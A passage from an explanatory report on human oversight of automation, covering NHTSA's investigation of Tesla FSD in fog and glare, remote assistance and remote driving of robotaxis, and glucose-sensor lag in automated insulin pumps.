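| Alert | 2.5 s | 10.2 s |
| Driver takes over | 5.2 s | 12.9 s |
| Distance left to the lorry | 239 m | less than 1 m |

With early recognition, the driver takes over about 140 m before the fog begins, far enough away to slow to 15 m/s (54 km/h) with moderate braking. At that speed, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels about 41 m between seeing the lorry and stopping. With late recognition, the driver takes over just as the car hits the lorry. The two columns differ only in the first interval on NHTSA's list, with the same alert, driver and brakes in both.

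Glare can leave less time to react, because it may have no visible edge. When a car comes over a hill into a low sun, the camera's picture can go from clear to white in less than a second.

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms. But a driver squinting into the sun can easily miss a yellow message on a screen, and in Bo Zhang's pooled results, people took over faster after a sound or a vibration than after a visual request alone.

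### Why a driver who can see the fog may need a warning

It may seem odd to warn drivers about fog they can see through the windscreen. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Ott was writing about a separate investigation into FSD and traffic violations, but the argument applies at least as well to fog, because anyone who drives into thick fog at 112 km/h is taking a risk, whatever is steering the car.

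Drivers can see fog without seeing how it affects the cameras. A driver who lowers the sun visor or puts on sunglasses may see well while the camera behind the windscreen is dazzled by the sun. The car keeps steering smoothly, which suggests that nothing is wrong. NHTSA wrote in its July letter that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for averting the hazard.

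At the start of the investigation, NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers might not realise that they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD. It also asked how each alert conveys the system's confidence in its ability to drive. The confidence displays in the icing and fog experiments conveyed this kind of information.

Some of Tesla's publicity would make a driver less likely to realize, without an alert, that the cameras cannot see. NHTSA's July letter quotes Musk's reply to a claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight: "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another post, Tesla states that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied that he could, depending on the surrounding traffic. NHTSA asks Tesla whether such statements match what the system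 can do. A driver who believed them would have little reason to take over in fog, and might take the absence of an alert as confirmation that FSD could handle it.

A driver can also hold the wheel without being ready. Teslarati reports that in an earlier NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last seconds before a collision. In the crashes with emergency or roadside maintenance vehicles for which there was log data, only two drivers had received an alert in the preceding five minutes. NHTSA suggested that drivers may have crashed while doing what the system required of them.

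So drivers need a warning when the cameras cannot see, even though they can judge the fog for themselves. The lack of a warning doesn't excuse a driver who fails to slow down, but holding drivers responsible is of limited use if they don't know the one fact that would prompt them to act.

### Cameras alone, or radar as well

Musk gave two reasons for dropping radar, both quoted by Jalopnik. He said cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more error than information. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be enough.

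In theory, a second sensor should never make an estimate worse, because the software can weight each measurement by its accuracy, as the Kalman filter does. If fog raised the standard deviation of a camera's distance measurement from 4 m to 40 m, a radar with a standard deviation of 1 m would still keep that of the combined estimate at about 1 m.

But this works only if the software has a good estimate of each error and both sensors are measuring the same object. Car radars have traditionally been poor at judging height, so an echo from a sign above the road can look like a stopped vehicle in the lane and make the car brake unnecessarily. Many driver-assistance systems have therefore given little weight to stationary echoes, so they may also disregard a stationary lorry. Musk's first argument is much better than his critics allow, though it applies to bad sensor fusion as much as to radar.

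False braking continued after Tesla removed the radar. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, many of which were built without radar. In the July letter, NHTSA asks how Tesla has since reduced false braking linked to poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more real hazards. The suspicion is reasonable because reducing false alarms usually increases the number of hazards missed.

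A more obvious weakness of the comparison with human eyes is that people also crash in fog and glare. Careful drivers avoid this by slowing down, so a car whose camera sees as well as a person is safe in fog only if it drives as slowly as they would.

Radar would help most in thick fog at high speed. If the car needs half a second to react by itself at 31 m/s, it travels 15.5 m before braking and about 96 m in total before stopping. A radar that reliably identified the lorry from 100 m could therefore prevent the crash without the driver's help, even though the lorry is invisible beyond 60 m. Carrying on at that speed would still be unsafe, because radar can't read lane markings or traffic lights.

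Fog can interfere with lidar, the laser scanner that many other companies use, so Jalopnik's claim that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar is too optimistic. On the Black Hawk flights in Europe, fog obscured the laser but did not affect the radar. The claim is more plausible for lidar in glare, because lidar provides its own light.

Tesla's alternative is to change how it uses its existing cameras. According to NHTSA's closing document for the preliminary evaluation (2026), Tesla claimed on an April 2025 earnings call to have developed a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. A camera chip measures how much light reaches each point, and further processing turns these measurements into a picture, losing some detail in very bright and very dark areas. Tesla's idea is to feed the measurements directly to the neural network.

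This could help a lot if the detail is lost in the processing. Suppose a chip records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and a white lorry measures 3,920 against sunlit haze at 3,900. If the processing turns everything above 3,800 into plain white, the lorry disappears from the picture but remains in the measurements. If the sun is so bright that the lorry and the haze both exceed 4,095, the chip records the same number for each, and the lorry is missing from the measurements too.

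The method has less to offer in fog, where droplets scatter the light before it reaches the lens. Contrast falls roughly as

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−3d/V),

where C₀ is the contrast close up, d the distance and V the visibility, here the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 60 m, a camera that could detect a contrast of 1%, a fifth of that, would see the lorry at 92 m. At 31 m/s this adds about one second. It would just allow the car to stop if it braked by itself within 0.4 seconds, but it would not give a driver time to take over.

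NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide its tests of photon-counting, identify the cars and software versions that have it, and assess whether it would have helped in each crash. It has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The document's text is not public. The Romanian technology site Playtech points out, in *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, that the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow technical case.

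### Slowing down or refusing to engage

A car doesn't need a new sensor to slow down. If D is the visibility, a the braking rate and t the time before braking starts, the highest speed v from which a car can stop within the distance it can see satisfies

v × t + v² / (2a) = D.

With 60 m of visibility and braking at 6 m/s², a car that brakes by itself after half a second can travel at up to 24 m/s (86 km/h) and still stop within the distance it can see. If it relies on a driver who takes over in 2.7 seconds, the limit is about 15 m/s (55 km/h). If the driver needs 10 seconds, it is less than 6 m/s. A system that depends on its driver in fog should therefore drive much more slowly than one that can be trusted to brake by itself.

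Automatic slowing also protects a driver who has missed the alert, and the gradual loss of speed is a warning the driver can feel without looking at a screen. The main objections are that needless slowing annoys the driver and may surprise the traffic behind, and that stopping in the lane in thick fog is dangerous. Slowing also gives more time to respond only once the car has recognised that its view is poor, so it does not help when the system mistakes fog for an empty road.

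Refusing to engage in poor visibility is simpler than handing over control while the car is moving. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic, but only in daylight and clear weather, even though it had radar and lidar as well as cameras. Tesla could apply a similar rule at the start of a journey. But if fog or glare appears partway through, the car still has to hand over while moving, and the intervals on NHTSA's list apply again.

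Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November 2026. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list improved speed handling in "inclement weather" but give no speeds or visibility limits. They also list less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles. This weakens monitoring where it is more needed, because a faster car leaves an inattentive driver less time to recover.

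The new version also generates a realistic overhead view of the car's surroundings on the driver's screen. Like the synthetic terrain in a helicopter, this view would help in fog only if it clearly marked what the cameras could not see.

### Answers that are not public

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. In *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on the individual crashes, photon-counting, false braking and "Radar Saves Us". The 12 August deadline still applied to the requests for the time intervals, the reasons behind the quieter alert and Tesla's data on drivers' reaction times.

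That memo, dated 6 August, appears to be the latest public step in the case. There has been no sign since of a published answer, a recall or a decision to close the investigation, and in October Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described it as under way.

The answers may never be published in full. In 2024, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the parts it had marked in its first response confidential indefinitely, arguing that competitors would profit from them and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. In *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), NHTSA recorded that a later response had no public version because Tesla had requested confidentiality for all of it. Outsiders therefore can't check Tesla's claim about the three crashes or find out how many seconds of warning the other six drivers had.

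## Remote staff who assist driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis and shuttle buses often carry nobody who can drive, so when the software cannot determine what to do, it contacts a person in an office, who may be in another state or country. That person sees the street only through the vehicle's sensors, whereas a Tesla driver who gets no warning about the cameras can still look through the windscreen.

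Remote staff do two kinds of work. In remote assistance, they answer a question, approve a manoeuvre or suggest a route, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, they control the steering, acceleration and braking directly. An assistant's screen typically shows video from the vehicle, a map and a description of the problem. A remote driver also has a steering wheel and pedals, or a joystick.

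A slow connection causes more trouble for remote drivers, who tend to overcorrect, than for remote assistants. An assistant can take several seconds to answer a question, but the answer may be stale by the time the vehicle acts on it.

### From question to answer

A typical call begins when the vehicle encounters something it can't resolve, such as a junction where the traffic lights have failed. It slows or stops, then sends video and a question. An assistant accepts the call, assesses the situation and presses a button to answer, and the vehicle acts on that answer.

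When a driverless vehicle asks a remote assistant for help, the network is usually much faster than the person. Kerbl and colleagues found in 2025 that a picture took about 150 to 200 milliseconds to get from the camera to the operator's screen over LTE, a 4G mobile network. If an assistant takes 5 seconds to accept the call and 7 seconds to study a still picture, that picture is more than 12 seconds old when the answer reaches the vehicle. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 135 m in that time. With live video, the assistant can keep watching until they press the button. The answer might then be based on a view only a second old, but the same car still moves 11 m in that second.

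Some answers stay valid longer than others. A road closed for construction will probably still be closed in a minute, whereas a gap in traffic may last only a few seconds. The software can therefore record which image each answer refers to and discard the answer once it is too old for that type of question. It should also check the way ahead with the vehicle's own sensors before moving.

People may need more than seven seconds to understand the traffic on a busy street. In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, people placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They stopped getting better at placing the cars once the clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

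Lu and his colleagues studied drivers who take over from automation, but their participants sat at a monitor and joined each scene partway through, much as a remote assistant does. The finding matters most for questions about gaps, which depend on speed. A recording of the last few seconds before the vehicle stopped might help by showing how the scene developed. But watching it would take time, and the assistant could miss something in the live picture meanwhile.

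### Adding sensor data to poor video

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has run several experiments on helping remote assistants when the video is poor. In *Assisting the Remote Assistant*, Schrank, Wendorff and Oehl (2024) showed 117 people short clips of real city traffic online. They reduced the resolution of some clips, as a weak mobile connection would. They also overlaid some clips with the vehicle's lidar points, coloured by type of object, such as vehicle or pedestrian.

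The researchers reasoned that sensor data can still get through when the connection is too weak for sharp video, especially if the vehicle sends only the position and size of each object. A box around an object needs perhaps ten numbers, or 40 bytes, so 50 boxes updated ten times a second take 160 kilobits a second, compared with several thousand for sharp video.

Resolution affected how well people answered factual questions about the traffic. The effect of the lidar points depended on the resolution and appeared in perception, the lowest level of situation awareness. This suggests that the points helped people notice objects in a blurred picture, but it is much weaker evidence that they helped people predict what those objects would do, which a remote assistant has to do before approving a turn.

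In 2025, Schrank and other colleagues tested such an approval in a simulated left turn. They replaced the points with three-dimensional boxes and, to avoid clutter, drew them only around the road users that mattered for the turn. With the boxes, people caused fewer collisions, had better situation awareness and rated the display as easier to use. The benefit was greatest in fog with a moderate workload.

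### A left turn in fog

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (2026), Schrank, Kaas and colleagues repeated the left turn with 37 people and three camera positions. An automated shuttle bus stopped at a junction with two lanes in each direction, where it could not get the state of the traffic lights. The participant watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians, waited for a gap and pressed a button to approve the turn. The cars approached at 40 km/h, and in half the trials fog limited visibility to 25 m.

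The first-person view showed the road as a driver would see it. The third-person view came from above and behind the bus, and the bird's-eye view looked straight down. Everyone tried each view with and without fog, and with and without boxes, twice per combination, for 24 turns in all.

The averages below combine the three views. The fog figures are as published, and the clear-air figures were calculated from the study's other averages. The collision scores are probably the number of collisions per turn, because they go above 1. Awareness is a self-rating on the SART scale, from −14 to 46, and mental workload runs from 1 to 21.

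| | Clear, no boxes | Clear, boxes | Fog, no boxes | Fog, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to nearest oncoming car | 27.2 m | 26.9 m | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| Self-rated awareness | 24.7 | 26.5 | 10.6 | 23.9 |
| Mental workload | 10.7 | 10.3 | 17.6 | 12.5 |

In fog, the boxes brought collisions and safety distances back to about their clear-air levels. In clear air, they made almost no difference. This fits an online experiment in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025), in which 114 people watched a simulated vehicle get stuck in seven traffic situations. Some saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, some saw the objects coloured in, some saw both and some saw neither. The groups did not differ reliably in their understanding of the system, their awareness or their trust. Boxes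 seem to help mainly when people would otherwise miss the objects inside them.

People took longer to approve the turn with boxes, 28.3 seconds on average compared with 23.5 without. Schrank and colleagues suggest that participants traded speed for safety, waiting until they had found everyone they had to give way to. That can only be part of the explanation, because the boxes prevented collisions only in fog, yet the slowing did not differ reliably between fog and clear air. The extra information may also take time to read.

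Fog alone did not change how long people took, which is more worrying. A car that emerges from fog 25 m away at 40 km/h arrives in just over 2 seconds, before a bus could plausibly finish turning across two lanes. Nobody could have confirmed by eye that a gap was safe, but people approved turns anyway. They may have taken more risks because nobody could get hurt. Even in clear air they caused about one collision in every nine turns, far more than real drivers do, so the study is more useful for comparing displays than for estimating the danger on a real road.

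### Where to put the camera

Camera position made no overall difference to collisions, safety distance, awareness or workload. People decided about 3 seconds faster with the bird's-eye view than with the third-person view, but the effect was small.

The viewing position did matter in fog without boxes. The third-person view led to 0.65 collisions per turn, compared with 0.36 for the first-person view and 0.23 for the bird's-eye view. With boxes, all three rates fell to 0.12.

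It is unclear which of the two raised cameras did so badly. The study's table of camera positions lists the "third-person" camera as 30 m up and pointing straight down, and the "bird's-eye" camera as 7 m up and 12 m behind the front of the bus. These labels are evidently swapped. The discussion also contains a warning against the bird's-eye view because of its poor results, although it has the best published averages in fog. If the labels are swapped in the results too, the overhead view did worst, which would make sense for a camera looking down through 30 m of fog with 25 m of visibility.

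A designer shouldn't choose an unusual view just because it works well in clear weather. Participants in the study also saw only one view at a time, whereas a real assistant could use the driver's view to recognise objects and an overhead picture to judge distances.

### Boxes that are always right

The simulator had the exact position of every road user, so it could draw a correct box around a cyclist whom no camera could have seen. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, too, saw "a perfect system". On a real vehicle, the boxes come from cameras, lidar and radar, which fog can also affect, as it did the Black Hawk's laser.

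Even rare misses can matter a great deal. If the sensors detect each road user 98% of the time, and five are relevant to a turn, the chance that at least one has no box is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, but fog is likely to hide several people at once. An assistant who has seen a hundred correct pictures will probably assume an area without boxes is empty, much as people in the highlighting experiments overlooked unmarked targets.

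Asking a person to approve a turn that only the boxes make visible creates another problem. The vehicle already has the data behind the boxes, and it can calculate gaps faster and more consistently than a person can. The assistant adds something only by knowing or seeing what the software doesn't, for example that a police officer is waving traffic through. In thick fog, the assistant may be doing little more than approving the vehicle's own estimate.

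The display could at least shade everything beyond the distance at which the sensors can currently detect a pedestrian. The absence of a box would then be some evidence that the road is clear, but only inside that boundary. Experiments should also include boxes that are missing, late or in the wrong place, and count how often people notice these errors. Without such a test, the improvement from 0.41 to 0.11 shows only how much boxes can help under the best conditions.

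### Waymo's vehicles and the school buses

A remote assistant can also be wrong in good weather. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

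Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. One of its cars sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car set off, and nobody was hurt.

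The car had acted correctly until it received the remote agent's answer. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not include what the agent saw, how sharp the picture was or how long the agent looked. Flashing lights can appear dark in a single frame of video, but the day was clear and the stop arms should have been easier to see. The agent may also have inferred from traffic moving past the bus that its signals were off.

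The wording of the question can't have helped, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were not active, and the software could not tell which the agent meant. Two separate questions would have been safer. Waymo could also treat the two mistakes differently, since a wrong "No" sends a car past children, which is more dangerous than the unnecessary wait caused by a wrong "Yes". A second agent could check every "No", though two people looking at the same poor picture may make the same mistake.

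Most of the official record concerns the software. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. In its *Investigation* (2025), NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which does not mention remote staff, Waymo explained that after a software change, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. The fix had reached the whole fleet by 17 November.

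The problem continued after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while pupils were getting on and off buses, and says the company refused.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

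A remote agent's answer preceded at least one of these violations, the one in January. That case does not show how many of the others involved remote staff, and NHTSA's summary of the new inquiry does not mention remote staff. If any did, a software update that only stops the car from setting off on its own would not prevent them.

### Two Tesla crashes under remote driving

Tesla lets remote staff drive its taxis directly. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, based on data that Tesla reported to NHTSA and had previously asked it to keep confidential. Each car had a Tesla safety monitor aboard and no passengers.

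In July 2025, the monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took over. The operator increased the speed and drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator took control and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph (14 km/h).

The delay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At 14 km/h, a car moves about 1.2 m in 0.3 seconds, which is enough to spoil a tight manoeuvre but not to stop an operator from seeing a barricade. The operator might have misjudged the distance, had a poor view of the kerb or used the wrong control. Engadget gives no figures for the delay and does not describe what the operators could see. It is also unclear whether the car's own collision avoidance was active while they drove, or whether the safety monitors tried to brake.

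Two crashes also cannot show whether remote driving is more dangerous than remote assistance. That comparison would require knowing how often operators had taken over, and it would have to account for location, since remote driving is probably used mostly in places that are difficult to drive. The crashes do show that having a person aboard is not a sufficient safeguard, even at low speed.

### When many vehicles ask at once

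In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. One person for every 43 cars may be enough if few cars need help. If 1,000 cars in a city each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, about eight assistants will be busy on average. But if a power cut makes every car send a request every five minutes, the same city will need 100 assistants.

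On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm. Because the power cut disabled so many signals at once, these requests arrived together. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but that the surge of requests created a backlog and some cars waited in the road.

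A backlog also makes answers worse. An assistant with ten cars waiting is likely to spend less time on each, although people can need 20 seconds or more to judge speeds. Schrank and colleagues advise companies not to give remote assistants time-critical tasks or set time limits for their answers. This is sensible, but a car blocking a junction creates time pressure even without a formal limit, so the surest remedy is to reduce how often cars need help.

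### Losing functions one at a time

A vehicle can often keep driving safely with some restrictions when its sensing gets worse. To do this, it needs a monitor, which is separate software that checks the sensors, positioning and network link and determines which functions are still safe. Andreas Reschka and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig described such a system in 2012 for Leonie, a research car that drove itself in city traffic. The system restricted what the car could do as the car's performance declined.

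The following example shows why the restrictions should come in steps. It assumes the vehicle reacts in half a second, brakes at a gentle 4 m/s² to protect standing passengers, and takes 6 seconds to turn left across traffic moving at 40 km/h. An oncoming car travels 67 m during the turn.

| Distance at which the sensors reliably detect a vehicle | Highest speed at which the vehicle can stop in time | Left turn across traffic |
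|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 95 km/h | Allowed |
| 40 m | 58 km/h | Not allowed |
| 10 m | 26 km/h | Not allowed |

With a range of 40 m, the bus can still follow an ordinary city street at the usual speed, but it has to avoid left turns across traffic. It could do this without calling anyone, for example by turning right three times instead. The monitor should also wait before restoring a function, perhaps until the range has stayed above the limit for 30 seconds. Otherwise, drifting fog could cause the monitor to repeatedly allow and forbid left turns while the bus is in the junction.

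A vehicle that may have to ask for help should also avoid routes with poor mobile coverage, or stop somewhere safe before it loses the connection. All these precautions depend on the monitor recognising that the sensors have got worse, which NHTSA alleges Tesla's cars failed to do.

### When stopping is dangerous

If no restriction is enough, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually by stopping in its lane or pulling over. Stopping keeps the vehicle from hitting anything, but other vehicles can still hit it. A bus that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that continues slowly for another 20 m. On a motorway in thick fog, drivers behind may be unable to stop within the distance they can see. A stopped vehicle can also block a fire engine.

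The manoeuvre can also do harm if the vehicle misclassifies what has just happened. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her and came to a stop. Its sensors had lost track of the woman underneath it, and it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

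A remote assistant might have recognised that the taxi should stay still, but the taxi moved off before anyone could have understood the scene. The vehicle therefore needs a safe first response that does not depend on advice. After a collision, that usually means staying still until a person has checked around and under the vehicle, but on a level crossing it means clearing the tracks. Designers have to design the vehicle in advance to distinguish these situations, and a stored map can help because level crossings rarely change location.

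### What the rules allow remote staff to do

EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives the remote operator a limited role. As Schrank and colleagues summarise it, the operator can start a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, choose or change the route, and help passengers. The operator must be ready at all times in case the vehicle approaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The vehicle still controls its own steering, acceleration and braking.

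Like supervisory control, this division suits a link with a delay. It also means that the regulation allows the job the DLR participants were doing, but not the one the Tesla operators in Austin were doing. But confirming a manoeuvre can matter as much as driving. The vehicle can check for itself that no child is in front of it, but braking can't correct a remote operator's wrong answer about whether the law requires it to wait.

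California's current rules put more emphasis on how quickly a person responds. Companies must equip driverless vehicles so that police and firefighters nearby can speak to a remote operator. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, the company must respond within 30 seconds. This deadline forces companies to keep enough staff on duty for emergencies, which a general duty to be ready does not guarantee. The deadline does not limit how old the picture on the operator's screen may be when the call begins.

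## Automated insulin delivery from a lagging glucose sensor

People who wear an automated insulin pump oversee it day and night, while they work, eat, exercise and sleep. A parent oversees a young child's pump, often from another room. Remote assistants for driverless taxis, by contrast, work in shifts and respond to requests from the cars.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, and a severe shortage can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness or death. The usual target range for glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L).

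In an automated system, a sensor with a fine filament under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. Most systems adjust background insulin by themselves but rely on the wearer to request insulin for meals.

### Tissue glucose follows blood glucose

The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, and glucose takes time to get there from the blood. The usual model is

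dT/dt = (B − T) / τ,

where T is tissue glucose, B is blood glucose and τ is a time constant. *Limits to the Evaluation of the Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems* gives τ as roughly 11 minutes. Other estimates vary widely. *Estimating Plasma Glucose from Interstitial Glucose* cites lags from 0 to 45 minutes, though most researchers put the figure between 5 and 15. Wei, Lunn and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system*, found a median delay of 15.8 minutes between blood and sensor readings in 12 children and adolescents with an older sensor.

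The lag does little harm when glucose is steady, because T and B are then equal. But suppose blood glucose falls by 3 mg/dL a minute and τ is 10 minutes. Once tissue glucose is falling at the same rate, (B − T) / 10 = −3, so the sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high. The error grows to this size gradually, as the table shows for a fall that starts at 160 mg/dL.

| Minutes since the fall began | Blood glucose (mg/dL) | Tissue glucose (mg/dL) |
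|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 160 |
| 10 | 130 | 149 |
| 20 | 100 | 126 |
| 30 | 70 | 99 |
| 40 | 40 | 69 |

An alarm set at 70 would sound about ten minutes late, when blood glucose was already close to 40.

The lag also misleads people during recovery. If the wearer eats sugar and blood glucose starts rising 3 mg/dL a minute, tissue glucose keeps falling for another seven minutes because it is still higher than blood glucose. By then blood glucose has risen 21 mg/dL, while the sensor reading has fallen another 9. A worried wearer may eat more sugar than necessary, much as a remote driver with delayed video oversteers.

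Software can compensate for the lag by rearranging the equation to B = T + τ × dT/dt. A tissue reading of 99 that is falling by nearly 3 mg/dL a minute gives a blood estimate of about 70. Many sensors include such a prediction, but it magnifies random errors. If the latest of two readings taken five minutes apart is 5 mg/dL too high, the estimated slope is off by 1 mg/dL a minute, which adds another 10 mg/dL to the error.

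Insulin adds a longer delay, because rapid-acting insulin under the skin usually takes an hour or more to reach its peak effect. Pausing the pump doesn't stop the insulin already delivered from working. The algorithm therefore has to act on a forecast of glucose, and a person whose glucose is already low needs sugar.

### Pressure, tablets and vitamin C

Pressure on the sensor can cause errors unrelated to lag. When a sleeper rolls onto the sensor, the reading can drop while blood glucose stays the same. Brett Mensh and colleagues reported in 2013 that abnormal readings at night often coincided with volunteers lying on their sensors. The reading recovers when the sleeper turns over, but by then the pump may have paused insulin or an alarm may have woken the household.

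Some substances raise sensor readings, which is more urgent because the pump then gives insulin that the wearer doesn't need. Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025) warns that hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease, can raise the readings of Dexcom sensors. Taking more than 1,000 mg of vitamin C a day can raise those of a FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus.

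Paracetamol affects the glucose sensor in Medtronic's MiniMed 780G system. The *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* advises people who take the drug to set a higher glucose target for up to eight hours and to base meal doses on blood tests during that time. The pump has no record that the drug was taken, so these precautions depend on the user remembering how it affects the sensor.

### What two pumps do when readings stop

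The Omnipod 5 is a small pump that sticks to the skin. Every five minutes its algorithm predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and raises, lowers or pauses insulin accordingly. It always pauses insulin if the last reading was below 60 mg/dL, and it limits the maximum rate based on how much insulin the wearer has recently needed.

The MiniMed 780G can give a larger correction dose as often as every five minutes without the wearer's approval. Other manufacturers set tighter limits. Control-IQ, the algorithm in Tandem Diabetes pumps, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and diaTribe reports that it gives at most one automatic correction an hour.

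The Omnipod and the MiniMed also handle missing readings differently. The four-hour limit in the table comes from MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature*. SmartGuard is the 780G's automated mode.

| | Omnipod 5 | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Alert for missing readings | After 60 minutes | After 30 minutes |
| Change of mode | Limited mode after 20 minutes | Leaves automated mode after four hours of dosing from insulin history |
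| Return to full automation | When readings resume | May require a blood test |

In Limited mode, the Omnipod delivers insulin at the lower of the rate its algorithm has learned and the rate the wearer has programmed for that time of day. If it had paused insulin just before losing the signal at 2:00, it would enter Limited mode at 2:20 and resume insulin at 3:00. This is a sensible way to treat a stale observation, because a low reading justifies a pause for a while, but after an hour without a new one, the risk from having no insulin starts to matter more.

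The wearer and the pump may have different information. The Omnipod's algorithm runs on the pump, so dosing continues when the phone is out of range and its screen is out of date. The reverse can happen with a Dexcom sensor, because its own phone app may still receive readings that no longer reach the pump. A parent who sees a current reading in that app could easily assume that the pump is using it.

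### Alarms for people who are asleep

The Omnipod's missing-readings alarm plays a three-second tone and vibrates the phone every 15 minutes until someone acknowledges it, but a sleeping person can miss it. In a study published in 2005 by Bruce Buckingham and colleagues, children and adolescents who slept in a research clinic with an early glucose monitor woke to 29% of individual alarms and in 66% of the episodes in which alarms sounded. More than half the alarms were false, but the participants woke in every episode in which a blood test confirmed low glucose.

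That monitor is long obsolete, and a phone beside the bed may wake more people. But dangerous lows are rare, so even a fairly good alarm will often be false, as with the icing alarm. Joseph Shivers and colleagues argued in a 2013 commentary that frequent alarms lead people with diabetes to ignore their devices or switch them off. It is hard to blame this alarm fatigue on carelessness when false alarms have woken someone three times that week.

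A false alarm does more harm if the pump stops until someone answers it. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault. A wearer who slept through such an alarm from midnight until seven would go seven hours without insulin. The Omnipod handles missing readings more safely in this respect, because it resumes insulin even if nobody wakes up.

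### Three million sensors that might read low

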